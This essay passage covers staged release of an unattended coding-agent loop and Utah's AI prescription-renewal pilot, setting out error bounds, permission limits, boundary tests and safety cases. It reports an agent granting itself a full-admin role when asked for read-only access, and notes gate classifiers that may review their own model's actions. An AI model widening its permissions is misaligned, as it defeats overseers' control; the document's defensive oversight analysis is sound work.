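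Five of the 20 nightly changes are repairs to unreliable tests, which a person should keep reviewing because they alter part of the gate. The record for the other 15 is smaller, with 2,250 changes by night 150 and an upper limit of 0.13% on the rate of serious errors. If the team releases those 15 without review and audits 10% of them, it will spend a little over one and a half hours a day reading changes instead of five, saving about 100 hours a month. At the 0.13% limit, the 450 changes released each month would include about 0.6 serious errors. Release would therefore be worthwhile as long as a serious error took up less than about 170 hours of the team's time, even if full review would have caught every one.

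The whole plan, including ten days in shadow mode and 20 nights on low-damage actions, takes about six months if nothing goes wrong. Changes from those earlier stages don't count towards the 3,000 because a person was still approving some of the actions that produced them.

### Narrowing the scope instead of testing longer

Suppose the team will accept an expected loss of ten hours a month from serious errors. If each error loses the team 100 hours, that allows an average of one every ten months. To rule out a higher rate, the loop would have to run for three times that long, or about 30 months, without a serious error.

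Now suppose the team holds merged changes for three days before release and keeps the loop away from code that alters stored data. If most serious errors then surface on an internal copy and cost five hours to undo, the loop can afford two a month, and six weeks of clean nights are enough. The team has replaced more than two years of testing with a delay and a list of forbidden files. (It does have to check that people or tests actually find errors on the internal copy.)

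Producing more changes each night would gather evidence faster, but each change would have to be proportionally more reliable to keep the monthly loss the same, so neither period would get shorter.

Removing a permission saves even more time. To show that the agent tries to delete a colleague's branch less than once in 10,000 actions, the team would need 30 nights without an attempt, and the result would hold only for the version they tested. If the loop's credential can't delete those branches, the team can confirm this in a few seconds by trying to delete one and checking that the attempt is refused.

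### Changes that cancel the evidence

A record of clean nights describes one combination of model, instructions, tools, credentials and inputs. Changing any of these cancels some of it.

| What changed | What the team no longer knows | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | How often it attempts something dangerous, and how well the gate recognizes it | Planted actions, attacks on the boundary, and a period of full review |
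| The gate's model or rules | Miss rate and false-block rate | Planted actions, and a replay of last month's recorded actions |
| The prompt or standing instructions | What the agent and the gate treat as authorized | Past failures, ambiguous requests, and a period of full review |
| A tool | What the agent can do | Boundary tests, and the shadow stage for the new actions |
| A credential | The worst possible outcome | The worst-case condition, then boundary tests |
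| A data source | Who can plant text for the agent to read | Injection attacks placed in that source |

Some of these changes happen without the operator deciding anything. The prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned in July covered Claude Code 2.1.205, while the company's current documentation describes version 2.1.302. The model used for the gate can also change. Anthropic normally uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier, but if it is unavailable, Claude Code may use the session's own model, which would then review its own actions. An operator can now choose the classifier's model, but in some sessions Anthropic's server reviews the actions instead, so the operator should check the debug log to see which model answered.

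An agent can also try to widen its own permissions. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught this, but if it hadn't, every earlier calculation of the worst outcome would have been wrong.

The script that checks the boundary before the first unattended night is easy enough to run every evening. It can also use the loop's own credential to try to push to the main branch, merge a pull request, delete a dummy branch belonging to someone else and edit the gate's settings. The code host, the operating system or the network filter has to block each attempt. Asking the agent to make these attempts isn't an adequate test, because if it declined, the team wouldn't learn whether the boundary works.

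The script should also confirm that permitted actions succeed, since a container with a broken network connection would block everything and appear safe. Jarmak also checks a boundary in both directions and passes a configuration only when every row of the check holds. To test the change gate, the team can submit a change that should fail and confirm that the gate blocks the merge.

Under strict revalidation, a team that adopts a new model every three months will never complete 150 nights on any one model. It could count some of the old record towards the new version, but there is no accepted way to decide how much. For a loop that changes this often, most of the safety has to come from the boundary, which the team can retest in minutes.

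### Coding teams that stop at reviewed changes

Most of the customer deployments Anthropic has published resemble the reviewed-changes stage. Adobe's merchandising platform team keeps pricing and promotional pages current in more than 90 countries and 30 languages. Anthropic reports that the team's loop builds and verifies the pages in auto mode, then gives engineers finished pull requests to review. Nuro's research agents run overnight and also leave pull requests for review in the morning.

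These users' exceptions are more informative than their praise, which appears on the vendor's own site. According to Vorwerck, Zhou uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but not when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him. He reads each of those reviews before it goes out. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of platform engineering configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns auto mode off when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a plausible mistake would be, an informal version of the decision rule.

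All three ruled out unattended actions that affect other people or can't easily be undone, apparently without coordinating. None of these accounts includes an error rate.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The most detailed public example of a staged release comes from medicine. In October 2025, Utah signed a 12-month agreement that lets the health technology company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, and the service launched in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) restricts the system to drugs on a fixed list. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start or change a treatment. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

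The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of physician review. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in phase three, physicians check a random sample. The company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it can move to the next phase, but the letter does not set a numerical threshold for this.

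Published accounts differ on how many cases phase one covers. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and that, according to a co-founder, the company then samples 10%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives 250 patients in total, followed by 1,000 whose renewals physicians review afterwards, as does the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems. The total of 250 patients fits the state's letter better, because Fortune's account has no phase in which physicians review every renewal after the fact.

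The difference affects what an error-free result would show. If 250 renewals contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That limit would apply to each category of drug in Fortune's version, but only to the whole mix in the other version, where 250 renewals come to little more than one for each of the roughly 190 drugs on the list. Another 1,000 error-free renewals in phase two would lower the overall limit to 0.24%, but most individual drugs would still have only a handful of renewals each.

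The reviewers sometimes disagreed with the system. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered about three in ten of those referrals overly cautious.

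Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and that at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because it covered only the doubtful cases. Reviewing some of the approved renewals again might have revealed mistakes. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question it failed to ask.

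A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, and the findings in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* are fairly reassuring about the consequences. About three months after the launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had graded none of the reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". However, outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when they used the system adversarially.

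Doctronic's earlier test would have been a poor guide to these figures because it covered urgent-care visits, not renewals. In that test, which the company's proposal cites, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 cases. Doctronic told Fortune that the system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, without saying that the cases were urgent-care visits. The later 91% doesn't mean that the system got worse, because it measures agreement on renewals rather than on treatment plans.

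Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one after seven months. That may reflect the disagreements or a small number of patients, but the state hadn't advanced the system merely because time had passed. One of the co-founders said the company could now "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of its referrals too cautious. That might be an improvement, but the cases moved from referral to renewal would be the borderline ones, which the 91% figure wouldn't cover. TechTarget cites a warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, that vendors may change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

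Utah has since approved a second renewal system, from August AI, that will also start with review before release. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says prescribers will review refills afterwards only in later phases. The system's list has about 148 drugs, and the company will begin with the lower-risk ones, which is similar to releasing an agent's low-damage actions first.

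The state is also trying to define what counts as review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation from November under which "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Reviewing only a sample of outputs wouldn't qualify, so a system in phase three would count as autonomous or would need an approved written protocol.

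### A safety case for the nightly loop

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and examines how to apply it to frontier AI. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

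OpenAI gathered some of the material for a safety case in August 2026. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations, which it said helped it assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". A full safety case would also specify which results would be good enough to start the run and explain why those results from smaller runs should hold for a larger one.

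The main claim for the nightly loop might be that merging library updates and dead-code removals without individual review will take up less than ten hours of the team's time a month on average and never cause a loss the team can't repair. Five smaller claims would support it.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach production, secrets or other people's branches | Refused attempts in the evening's boundary test | The script omits a route |
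| Only changes that pass the gate can merge | Test changes that the gate rejected and the code host didn't merge | Someone has administrator rights and uses them |
| Fewer than 0.13% of these changes contain a serious error | 2,250 reviewed changes with none found | Reviewers missed some, or the errors come in clusters |
| The team finds and undoes a serious error before release | Practice reversals, timed, on an internal copy | The error appears only with real customers' data |
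| The first four claims remain true | Audits, and new tests after every change to the loop | A vendor changes something without the team noticing |

The third claim is the weakest because it depends on reviewers having found every error. A team can measure part of what reviewers miss by planting faulty changes among the real ones. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%, the limit would rise from 0.13% to about 0.19%. Twenty is a small sample, and the planted faults might be easier to spot than the agent's own, so the adjustment is probably too small.

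The ten-hour budget doesn't follow from the third claim alone either. At an error rate of 0.19%, the 450 monthly changes could include nearly 0.9 serious errors, so the average error would have to take up less than about 12 hours to stay within the budget. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth claim, and a team with limited time would do better to practise reversals than to collect another thousand clean changes.

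### Who checks the argument

The operator saves 100 hours a month if the safety case is accepted, so someone else should decide whether to accept it. In Utah, Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals behind the 91% figure. The state then began an independent review. In October it announced a network of outside evaluators to assess such products, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

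In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had entered the agreement without consulting it and asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for phase one, but it wouldn't be for phase three. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

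A company running a nightly loop can rarely hire outside evaluators, but it can choose a checker who would bear the losses from a failure and gain little from the savings, such as someone who handles customer support. That person should choose the planted actions, draw the audit samples, and have the authority to move the loop back a stage without asking the operator. Outside evaluators paid by the operator are less independent than they appear, particularly if the operator decides which results to publish.

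Such a checker is also biased. They will take the blame for an accident but not for hundreds of hours of unnecessary review, so they may keep asking for one more month of evidence. The operator and the checker should therefore agree on the thresholds before the first night in shadow mode, when neither knows how the loop will perform.
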